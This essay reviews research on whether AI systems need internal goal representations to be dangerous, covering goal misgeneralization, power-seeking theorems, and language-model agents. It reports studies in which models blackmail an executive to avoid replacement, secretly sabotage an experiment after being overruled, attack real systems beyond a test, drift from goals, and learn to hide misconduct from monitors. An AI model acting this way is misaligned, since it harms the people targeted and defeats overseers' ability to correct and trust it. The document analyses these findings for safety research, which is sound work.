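Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, described the dispute as a trade-off between storage space and time, and considered both extremes undesirable. In 1996 Jonsson and Bäckström proved a limit on the trade-off. They translated a notoriously hard kind of logic puzzle into planning problems, so that a plan exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A universal plan that was small, fast and always reached the goal when possible would solve all these puzzles quickly, which would contradict a widely held conjecture in complexity theory. If that conjecture is true, a designer can cover every case with a huge table, or with a small planner that may run for an extremely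 long time, but not with anything both small and fast.

That limit applies to every mechanism, whether or not it represents a goal. Storing (8, 3) doesn't help Robot A overcome the limit, but planning for longer can.

Converting a nondeterministic automaton to a deterministic one, a standard procedure in computer science, can increase a machine's size just as dramatically. A nondeterministic automaton, a simple machine that can follow several possibilities at once, needs only 21 states to check whether the 20th symbol from the end of a string is a 1. A deterministic automaton, which follows one possibility at a time, needs over a million states for the same check. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* uses this conversion to illustrate that two machines can behave alike but work differently inside. It also raises the question of how much "cached optimization" a set of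 heuristics can hold.

For a trained network, the answer depends on how much structure its situations share. On a clear floor, the rule "go east or west to the right column, then north or south to the right row" replaces all 10,000 entries. With 20 doors, a few exceptions to this rule may be enough if most of the doors are out of the way. But if the doors form a maze, opening one can change the best first move at the other end of the building. The network then has to trace routes as it runs, as the Sokoban networks do, so its policy is no longer compiled in the strict sense.

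### The lander that follows red

In 2020 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett described a system that doesn't search and can still go wrong in a competent way. Engineers train a lunar lander in simulation and reward it for touching down on a landing pad, which is the ground between two flags. In every training run the pad also happens to be red. The lander might learn something like this:

```
loop:
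    if red ground is to the left:    left thruster 45%, right thruster 50%
    if red ground is to the right:   left thruster 50%, right thruster 45%
    if red ground is directly below: both thrusters 35%
```

Barnett called this a *switch-case agent*, after the programming construct that picks an action based on which case applies. If the real landing site has a blue pad and a red crater, the lander will steer skilfully into the crater. Barnett pointed out that the lander isn't literally "mistaken". It located the red ground correctly, so better information won't change where it lands.

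Evan Hubinger, a co-author of the work on learned optimization that Barnett was challenging, replied that this is just optimization with an objective chosen by a switch statement. Barnett answered with the example of a person instructed to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. Saying that this person maximises "being a doctor if heads and a lawyer if tails" only repeats the instructions.

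Barnett expected an inspection method that looks for a single well-defined objective to fail on a switch-case agent, but Hubinger thought researchers could read a fixed set of cases fairly easily. He was more concerned about systems whose objectives change as a result of their own optimization, as people's objectives seem to.

Hubinger also replied that a system needs optimization to be capable enough to pose a serious risk, although he was quite uncertain about this. Barnett had already argued in his original post that the cases could call powerful subroutines, such as "prove this theorem" or "compute the fastest route to Paris". When a commenter objected that finding the fastest route is a search, Barnett agreed, but said that the fault lies in the rules that decide when to use the search, not in the search itself. The same commenter asked why humans evolved to search through possible actions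 if bundles of heuristics would have worked as well.

Barnett's defence of the subroutines shows that a dangerous fault can lie outside the objective of a search. But in defending them, Barnett also concedes a good deal to Hubinger, because a route-finding subroutine has a slot for its destination, which the rules fill. The more capable version of Barnett's agent therefore represents goals temporarily, although it has no standing representation of a goal.

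It isn't clear that the simple lander lacks a goal representation. If an engineer swapped its red detector for a blue one, the same three rules would land it on blue ground. The detector works like a goal slot in that respect, although it represents a fact about the ground rather than an outcome. Robot B is a clearer example of a system with no goal representation.

### Coins, walls and keys

Barnett's lander was a thought experiment, but Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained networks that failed in the same way, as described in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. One of them learned CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for touching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles but usually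 ran past the coin to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. They define the goal by behaviour. Their formula compares the explanation that a system is pursuing some reward with the explanation that it is just following a fixed policy. In a small grid, the formula gave a probability above 99.9 per cent that a policy was goal-directed when it reliably went to where the goal used to be. It gave about 7 per cent for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck everywhere else.

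The formula doesn't require either policy to contain a goal. Langosco and colleagues say that misgeneralization can occur without mesa-optimization and that their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimization.

Another of their experiments shows that searching inside a system for its goal could be misleading. The training method used an *actor*, which chooses moves, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come and helps to train the actor. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, by the wall where the coin used to be, and having a coin in the level made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went straight through and kept moving right in all 114 runs in which it reached the wall. Anyone who had inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have expected it to stop there.

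Langosco and colleagues also tried a game with keys and chests that Barnett had suggested. Opening a chest uses up a key, and only opening chests earns a reward. They trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. It occasionally got stuck trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many it was carrying. A rule such as "head for anything that looks like a key" would explain this behavior and requires no planning.

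Researchers have found the CoinRun failure easy to reproduce and easy to fix. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline meant to measure how often an agent would reach it by accident. Even this small difference could be due to the agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues had already found that placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of each level learned to find them anywhere.

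These were small networks playing a simple game, and the fix depended on knowing what to vary. An engineer who didn't realise that every landing pad in the simulator was red would have no reason to add blue ones.

### Obstacles nobody prepared for

An agent that always runs to the right can do harm only where running to the right still works. The AI safety researcher Jeremy Gillen thinks that a system capable of original research can't rely on a fixed behavior like this. He and Peter Barnett make the argument in a 2024 report, *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*.

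They start from the kind of work people will want AI to do, such as curing cancer. People can describe the result they want, but nobody knows the steps. The system will meet many obstacles that nobody listed in advance, so training can't have stored a strategy for each one. It has to work out strategies as it goes, which requires some way to recognise which actions would lead to the result. Gillen has since put the point more strongly, writing that the system must choose its actions for reasons that trace back to the intended outcome. He once believed that language models with only a little reinforcement learning would be both useful and safe, but now thinks he failed to consider what research ability would require.

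The report gives a simple test for whether a goal concerns outcomes. If A stands for the system's early actions, S for the later state of the world and G for success, then

P(G | S, A) = P(G | S)

In other words, once we know how things turned out, we can judge whether the system succeeded without knowing what it did. "The parcel is in the dock" passes this test, but "Keep to the left-hand wall" fails because we can't tell from the parcel's final position which way the robot went.

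The answer depends on whether obstacles are similar enough for stored responses to cover them. Suppose a project meets 30 obstacles, each of one of ten kinds. If the right response depends only on the kind, ten stored responses are enough, and a system like Blockhead could finish the project. If it depends on the whole sequence of obstacles so far, there are 10<sup>30</sup> sequences to prepare for, while a planner needs only 30 calculations. Routine work is probably closer to the first case and original research to the second, where Gillen's argument seems strong.

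Such a system would not necessarily have a cleanly separate component for its goal. The 2024 report, whose main conclusion is about behaviour, suggests that storing the desired outcome is an efficient way to deal with new obstacles, but it also predicts that the insides of trained systems will be "a mess", like those of evolved systems.

A commenter on Gillen's later post distinguished systems that pursue one goal in every context from systems that can pursue goals competently but take a different one from each context. The commenter thought that high capability implies only the second kind, and that the first is much more obviously dangerous. Gillen largely agreed about what high capability implies, but thinks the second kind is unstable. In Gillen's example, a person who drops everything at the sight of ice cream will be worse at other things, notice this, and try to change. Gillen argues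 that competent research requires some long-term goals, which would put similar pressure on a system to change its other tendencies. Another commenter replied that extremely good research may require the ability to pursue a goal, but not the habit of steering everything towards one.

That exchange matters for tool AI because only the first kind of system has a standing goal. Gillen's point about ice cream gives a reason a standing goal might develop, but little indication of how quickly or how often that would happen.

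### A world model, or also a goal slot?

Gillen's argument is informal, but Richens and colleagues make part of it precise with a theorem that recovers a world model from an agent's responses to many goals.

Their method is to offer the agent either-or goals and see which option it pursues. They describe a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. If it heads for the engineer, and it is known to perform well, then finding the engineer is probably the more reliable option. With enough questions of this kind, an observer can estimate the probability that any given action leads to any given result. If the true probability is P, the error is at most

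√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is again the number of sub-goals the agent can chain together and δ its relative failure rate. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.11 when n is 50 and about 0.03 when n is 500. Even an agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate must encode a model about that accurate if it can chain 5,000 sub-goals.

The theorem doesn't apply to agents whose goals concern only the immediate result of their next action, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover even a partial model from such an agent's policy. They also stress that the theorem shows a policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it, for instance to plan.

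In the table with 10,000 entries, the entry for a robot in (2, 3) and a dock in (3, 3) is "east". Someone who knows that each move leads to a single neighbouring cell can use many such entries to reconstruct what the moves do. But the robot only looks up one entry at a time and never predicts anything.

The agents in the theorem have a goal slot more or less by definition, since they have to respond to whatever goal they receive. But a user fills that slot, so the theorem doesn't show that a capable agent must develop a standing goal.

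Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, come closer to the case of a fixed goal. They hold the goal constant, change the environment, and prove that an agent that still does well across a large enough range of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of whatever its success depends on. The proof covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as classifying an image, so it doesn't apply to a robot that moves parcels. It also assumes that the observer knows the goal, and it doesn't require the agent to store that goal.

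Two papers from 2026 extend this line of work. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* covers environments that are partly hidden from the agent, and agents with a narrower range of goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* proves that an agent that performs consistently well on certain prediction tasks must keep track in its memory of distinctions that matter for prediction. Both results are about knowledge of the world, so a network could satisfy either and still have its goal spread through all its responses.

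### What retargetability assumes

Another set of theorems is about power, in the sense of keeping options open. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, explain the idea with the game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can get either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 points in some order. Death is worth the most in two of the six possible orders, and the player has to go right to get the best outcome in the other four.

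A decision procedure is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if rearranging its settings can switch its choice from the first set to the second. If every setting that leads to death has n distinct rearrangements that lead to survival, with no overlap between those of different settings, then

settings that lead to survival ≥ n × settings that lead to death

among all the rearrangements of any given setting. In Pac-Man, n is 2.

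This assumes nothing about what is inside the procedure. One of Turner and Tadepalli's examples takes a number from 1 to 6, goes to the ghost if the number is 1, and survives otherwise. Unlike a procedure that always goes to the ghost, it is retargetable, even though it has nothing that resembles a goal.

For trained systems, the settings are typically the reward function, and Turner and Tadepalli write that "retargetability is a property of the policy training process". The resulting policy may not be retargetable, as the `compile` program illustrates. Suppose the storeroom has a pit in (5, 5) that no robot can leave. Of the 100 tables, one for each possible destination, only one sends the robot into the pit, and the other 99 steer around it. If the pit were a place where a technician switches robots off for good, 99 of the 100 tables would keep the robot from being switched off, though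 none of them would represent a destination or the switch.

But if the technician moves to a cell on Robot B's route after the engineers have compiled the table, Robot B will drive straight to him. Robot A will go around him once someone updates its map. Training can produce a tendency to avoid shutdown without any goal representation, but that tendency may not survive a change in how shutdown works.

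In a passage they label as speculation, Turner and Tadepalli suggest that a very capable trained agent may be optimizing goals it represents internally, and that different rewards would produce different goals. They also list cases that their results don't cover or that aren't worrying, such as successfully aligned systems, or systems that are retargetable only over immediate actions, not final outcomes. Retargetability also depends on capability. DQN, an older learning algorithm, never gets out of the first room of the game Montezuma's Revenge, so no choice of reward for items in other rooms can make it leave.

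Several recent papers question how much such theorems predict. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that neither the theorems nor the informal arguments establish a claim strong enough to support fears of an existential catastrophe. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the results describe tendencies across many possible goals, "not facts about any fixed agent", and leaves open whether today's most advanced systems represent shutdown as a cost. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for many goals, and argues that this idea is more likely to predict what AI systems do if they have a chance at absolute or nearly absolute power.

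The 99 tables show why the criticism is fair. They provide information about `compile`, but someone who wants to know what a particular robot will do still has to look at that robot's table or watch it drive.

### Three kinds of danger

Whether a system needs a goal representation to be dangerous depends on the kind of harm. Some harm comes from a fixed pattern of behaviour, as when Robot B drops parcels down the stairs. To cause this kind of harm, a system only has to tell situations apart well enough to carry out the pattern. If a company installed the same faulty dosing table in 10,000 insulin pumps, the pumps could kill many people without representing any outcome.

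Hardly anyone would deny that such a network can be dangerous, but people disagree about how dangerous. Hubinger doubts that systems without optimization would be capable enough to pose a serious risk. People can also often stop a fixed pattern once they notice it, just as a crate stops Robot B, but this may come too late if the harm is quick or irreversible. Given Ginsberg's concession, a machine may be able to do serious harm using only responses to likely situations.

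Another kind of harm continues even when people try to prevent it. If workers block the stairwell and the robot finds another way down, it is adapting to obstacles. Stored responses can be enough for familiar obstacles, and Chapman would expect them to handle many cases. For unfamiliar obstacles, the system needs information about what its actions would lead to, and something that makes it favour actions that lead to a particular result. The second of these is at least a rudimentary goal representation, though it needn't be a slot. For example, a robot that redraws its map of distances to the stairwell whenever someone moves a crate would keep finding a way there, although changing any one number on the map would not redirect it.

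Barnett and Hubinger disagree about whether the part that has gone wrong must be a search. Gillen expects the whole system to behave as if it were pursuing an outcome, at least on tasks as hard as original research. None of them has shown that a system could overcome a long series of truly new obstacles without at least temporarily representing what it was trying to achieve. So a network with no goal slot could be dangerous in this way, but one with no goal representation at all is a much less plausible threat.

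The last kind of danger is concealment, which doesn't always require strategy. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that punishing a system whenever people see it seeking power could inadvertently reward it for doing so discreetly, or where nobody is monitoring closely. Suppose engineers reward Robot C for speed in the storeroom and penalise it whenever a camera records it scraping a shelf. It may learn to take faster routes that scrape shelves only in the one aisle without a camera. A table with 100 entries could do the same without representing the camera or the engineers.

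*Strategic* concealment means hiding from monitoring that the system hasn't encountered before. To do that, a system has to represent what its overseers can observe and how they would react. It also needs an aim that getting caught would frustrate, and the aim has to last at least as long as the deception. Carlsmith thinks such an aim could be messy, with no separate component representing it, while Belrose and Pope doubt that training is likely to produce schemers.

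Engineers could move the camera to find out which kind of concealment this is. A robot that has only learned to cut corners in one aisle will keep doing so in full view. A strategic robot might switch to another aisle or stop until the engineers lose interest. If it stopped, its record would look the same as that of a robot that never scrapes shelves.

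## Where are the goals of a language-model agent?

A language-model agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, carrying out what the model writes and showing it the results. Suppose the storeroom gets one, called Robot D. Its program looks roughly like this:

```
run_agent(instructions):
    notes = instructions
    repeat:
        reply = model(notes)
        if reply is "finished": stop
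        result = carry_out(reply)
        notes = notes + reply + result
```

If the instructions are "take the parcel to (8, 3)", the model writes a move, the wheels carry it out, and the program adds the move and the new position to the notes. The weights don't change during the job, so anything the robot needs to remember about it has to be in the notes.

A technician can redirect Robot D as easily as Robot A by changing "(8, 3)" to "(2, 9)" before the run. The *prompt*, the text that the model receives, therefore works as a goal slot outside the weights, and it is empty until somebody fills it, like `utility` in Karnofsky's program.

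But the model has to treat the first line of the notes as something to bring about and the later lines as reports of what has happened, although they are all text. Robot A's programmers wrote the code that uses two numbers as a destination, whereas training produced whatever does the same job in Robot D. A model trained only to continue text might respond to "take the parcel to (8, 3)" by writing more instructions for warehouse staff. So the text contains the content of Robot D's goal, but the weights make that text work as a goal.

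### A party in Smallville

In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) put 25 such agents in a simulated town called Smallville, with a version of ChatGPT choosing what each one did. Every agent started with a paragraph about its job, character and relationships. One agent, Isabella, ran events at a café and also started with the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party there. Over two simulated days, Isabella invited friends and customers and got one of them to help decorate. Nobody had scripted the invitations or the decorating. Twelve other agents heard about the party and five came.

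Each agent's program saves its experiences as sentences in a long file, the *memory stream*. The file is too long to show the model all at once, so the program scores each memory and puts only the best ones in the prompt:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency falls by 0.5 per cent for every simulated hour since the program last retrieved the memory, so a memory left alone for two days keeps about 79 per cent of its recency value. The model rates importance from 1 for brushing teeth to 10 for a break-up. The program then rescales each term to between 0 and 1. A goal in the file can guide the agent only when it scores high enough for the program to include it in the prompt. In an interview, an agent called Tom remembered its plan to discuss the local election at Isabella's party, but wasn't sure there was a party.

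Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use these agents as their main example of AI systems with desires. They propose that an agent desires something when its memory contains a sentence saying so. The sentence meets Fodor's requirements for a desire because it has a meaning and helps cause the agent's actions. They write, "Their language of thought is English!" The Isabella agent also satisfies the dispositional account, because its conversations over the two days are hard to explain unless it wanted to hold the party. (They overstate slightly when they write that it invited every resident.) They are less sure about a language model without the memory and the loop, which may not have stable enough desires to count as an agent.

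A user can rewrite these goals by typing as an agent's "inner voice", which serves as a swap test. The John agent passed this test. When a user told it to run for office, it decided to run and told its family.

The text didn't fully determine what the agents did, however. Of the seven agents that heard about the party and stayed away, three gave other commitments as the reason. The other four said they were interested but had made no plan to go. The Isabella agent rarely refused other agents' suggestions for the party, such as a Shakespeare reading and a networking event, although these didn't suit the character in its description. When later asked whether it liked English literature, it said it was very interested. Park and colleagues suspect that the cause is *instruction tuning*, the training that makes chat models follow requests. If they are right, a disposition in the weights gradually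 changed the interests that the agent's memory described.

### Changing the goal halfway through

After a hundred moves, Robot D's instructions are one line at the top of a long record of its own behaviour. If that record influences the model as much as the instructions do, the instructions in the slot will have less effect on what the robot does as the job goes on.

*Goal drift* is an agent's tendency to depart from its assigned goal over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in models that managed an imaginary investment fund. They took a behavioural approach based on Dennett's and made no claims about the models' internal states. The prompt assigned one goal, either high profits or low carbon emissions, and the available shares forced a choice between the two. The models then received news reports and emails that favoured the other goal but contained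 no instruction to switch. A model that puts 80 per cent of its budget into shares that serve its assigned goal in a run without this pressure, and 60 per cent in a run with it, has a drift score of 0.2.

With a prompt that simply gave profit as the goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. More forceful wording greatly reduced drift. The models had more trouble when they had to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. They were more likely to keep the wrong shares they already owned than to buy new ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 of these runs, but it sometimes failed to sell all the old ones.

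Arike and colleagues tried to find out why the models drifted. When they replaced the first phase with filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the instructions wasn't the main cause. When they replaced the model's own messages with nonsense, the models increasingly failed to act on their instructions as the number of nonsense messages grew. This suggests that the models were partly copying the pattern of their earlier replies, although most of the correlations behind that explanation weren't statistically significant.

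Newer models do much better on the original test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found almost no drift over 30 rounds in any of the models they tested except the old GPT-4o mini. But when other models took over a fund after GPT-4o mini had already drifted from its goal, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. Most models recovered better in a second simulation, in which they decided the order in which to treat patients in an emergency department, so the effect depends heavily on the task.

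Menon and colleagues also directly tested the prompt as a slot for the goal. They had a model pursue profit for 15 rounds, then edited the original instructions, without announcing the change, so that the goal was to cut emissions, and let the model continue for ten more rounds. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently went on pursuing profit, but the version of Sonnet that reasons before answering usually switched. Menon and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models that kept pursuing profit had missed the change or had chosen to follow their own precedent.

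Two goals can also compete in one prompt. In another test, the developer asked for profit in the instructions, and the user asked for low emissions in the message directly after them. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the developer every time, while the Gemini models mostly followed the user. The Gemini models could evidently read the developer's instructions, since they had switched reliably when those instructions changed. The models differed in how much weight training had led them to give each source.

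These models resemble the overtrained rats, which kept pressing the lever for food they no longer wanted. But the rats needed hundreds of rewards to form a habit, and they kept it between sessions. A language model can form a habit within a single run, even from another model's behaviour, and loses it when someone deletes the notes.

### When the assigned goal doesn't explain the conduct

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers an ordinary business goal and control of a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, the emails show that an executive plans to replace the model that afternoon and is having an affair. In some versions, the model's assigned goal, such as advancing American industry, conflicts with the company's new strategy. Other versions leave out the conflict, the threat of replacement, or both.

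Without a conflict or a threat, the models hardly ever acted harmfully. Either one alone was enough to make some models blackmail the executive or leak documents. In one version of the blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs.

In the runs with a conflicting goal, the company has changed its goal without updating the prompt, so the model is pursuing the goal it was given, by means that nobody approved. The runs with only a threat of replacement are harder to explain, because no instruction asked the model to preserve itself. That doesn't prove it had a standing goal of survival. It may resist because being replaced would prevent it from finishing its assigned work. It may also be continuing a familiar kind of story, in which a cornered AI fights back. The model's behaviour also depended on more than the goal and the threat. In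 a separate comparison, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and 6.5 per cent of those where it wrote that it was a test.

Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, found other failures in newer models. They distinguish *harmful compliance*, in which a model carries out a harmful request, from *agentic misalignment*, in which it pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions. In one fictional scenario, an AI company's research agent has to run an experiment that would remove a model's internal representations of introspection. The message history shows that the agent has already objected and that the project lead has overruled it.

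Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Ten of the other models never interfered secretly in 200 combined runs, although several often interfered openly. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13 of 20 runs. Lynch and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank models because they had searched for scenarios that produced failures, partly by testing Gemini 3.1 Pro itself.

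The assigned task can't explain the interference, since the agent was told to run the experiment. The notes explain some of it. Gemini learned about its earlier objections by reading old messages, so it picked up a second aim from the same text as the first, although no one had presented the second as an instruction. But every model received the same history, and they responded very differently. The grid-world agent's attraction to a useless key is a milder example, because its prompt contained the key but no reason to want it.

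### The July incident

Some agents do harm while apparently pursuing exactly what someone asked for. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well several models could hack by having them retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on and some safety filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and discovered that agents had acted against real people and organisations.

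Claude Mythos 5 had done so in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. AISI reported no real-world harm.

The flag explains why the model was attacking anything, but not why it went beyond the test. An obvious explanation is that it believed the people it targeted were part of the simulation. To examine this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the test in a simulated environment (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid justifications. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The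 researchers found similar results in other developers' models.

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the model's failure to act as intended as one contributing cause of the incident. If Mythos 5 attacks even when it can say that real people would be harmed, a sincere belief that everyone is simulated probably isn't the whole explanation. Its written claim that they are simulated may sometimes affect its behavior as little as the sticker on Robot B's casing affects Robot B's.

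This is a problem for anyone who hopes to find an agent's goals by reading its reasoning. Okcu and colleagues found that an added sentence could change what their grid-world agent did next, so written reasoning can guide behaviour. But this doesn't show that a model acts on every reason it writes down.

In four other incidents, the false belief came from the prompt. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet, and they gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe, which suggests such incidents are rare. But the search began with signs of internet access, so it would have missed agents that overreached in other ways.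 In October 2026, OpenAI also disclosed that some of its agents had gone beyond what routine instructions allowed.

All of these cases could occur without a hidden goal, if a model pursues its assigned goal very persistently and gives too little weight to limits that its instructions leave out. Its developers could try to add the missing limits to the prompt, but that may not always be enough, since some of the fund-managing models kept to their old goal after researchers edited the prompt. The developers may have to change the model's dispositions by further training.

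### A character instead of a goal

Training can also change how a model behaves in many unrelated situations at once. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, it gave malicious or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, including some in favour of AI enslaving humans, whereas the original GPT-4o gave none.

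The researchers trained another copy on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for it to teach a security class. That copy didn't become hostile, so learning to write insecure code can't alone explain the first copy's hostility in other answers. A plausible explanation is that the first copy had learned to behave like an assistant that would secretly give people bad code.

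*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports evidence for this from inside the model. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after similar training and identified several features related to characters, or *personas*. The most influential one responded strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made the original model give harmful answers, and weakening it made the retrained model behave better. Further training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour also undid most of the damage.

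By the standard used for the maze and Sokoban networks, this is evidence of influence and perhaps of redirection, since the model uses the same machinery to act like someone else. But the feature represents a type of speaker, not an outcome, so it isn't a goal representation. The model could keep the same character throughout and work out new aims from it as the situation changes. An actor playing a miser doesn't need a list of everything the miser wants, because he can decide in each scene what a miser would do.

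If this is right, a researcher who searched such a model for a stored outcome might find nothing, even though a single edit could change its behavior on a wide range of tasks. This is also relevant to the argument that a tool's answers won't all push in the same direction unless a standing goal connects them. A malicious character could make many answers worse without such a goal. But those answers wouldn't necessarily form a plan, since bad medical advice to one user does nothing to advance a scheme suggested to another.

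"Character" may be too strong a word. Wang and colleagues labeled each feature by looking at the text that activated it, and a feature that responds to villains' speech might represent a hostile tone more than a whole personality. The retrained GPT-4o also answered most of the selected questions without any sign of malice, so whatever it had learned didn't always control its behavior.

### Failures with no consistent aim

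An agent's failures may not point towards any goal or character. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, measures how much of a model's error is consistent. The researchers gave models the same problems many times and divided the error into *bias*, which is the same on every attempt, and *variance*, which differs between attempts. They define incoherence as the share that comes from variance:

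incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose two robots are meant to stop in column 8. One always stops in column 11. The other stops in column 5 half the time and column 11 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 9. The first robot's incoherence is 0, and we can predict its next run by assuming that it is trying to reach column 11. The second robot stops in column 8 on average, so its bias is 0 and its incoherence is 1, and we can't predict where it will stop by assuming that it is trying to reach any single column.

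Hägele and colleagues found that models became less coherent the longer they reasoned or acted. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy problems, but on the hardest problems they were often no more coherent, and sometimes less. The researchers suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

Incoherence is a proportion, however, so it can rise while a model improves. If bias² falls from 9 to 1 and variance falls from 9 to 4, incoherence rises from 50 to 80 per cent, even though total error falls from 18 to 5. Many of the problems also tested whether the model could find a right answer. A model that gives several different wrong answers to a hard science question might still avoid replacement quite consistently.

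How consistent a system's behaviour looks also depends on what an observer measures. Robot A might take a different route on every run because of the crates, and someone who recorded only its moves would find them erratic, even though it always reached the dock. Similarly, Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, but it used several different methods, including altering configuration files and rewriting code. "Trying to stop this experiment" is a useful description of that behaviour, at least within the scenario.

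GPT-5.5 is harder to describe in this way. Lynch and colleagues also tested it on the laptop of a fictional company founder who was hiding from his investors a payment to himself. In one run it sent the investors a misleading figure and removed the payment from a spreadsheet, but refused to falsify the minutes of a board meeting. In another it refused to send the figure. In a third it sent the figure, then found stronger evidence of fraud and warned the investors, against the founder's wishes. Neither "help the user" nor "protect the investors" fits all three runs. The conversations differed, so some of the variation may have been a reasonable response to different evidence. But someone who saw only one run could easily have attributed a goal to the model that the next run would contradict.

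An inconsistent agent can still do serious harm in a single run, but it can't easily carry out a harmful plan that takes many steps. If it has a 90 per cent chance of staying on course at each step and never recovers from a mistake, it will complete 30 steps only about 4 per cent of the time. An agent that notices and corrects its mistakes will do far better, and developers want agents to do this because it makes them more useful. Menon and colleagues point out that the trouble agents have sticking to a goal over long tasks currently limits the risk from deceptive ones, and that agents more resistant to drift may also be harder to correct.
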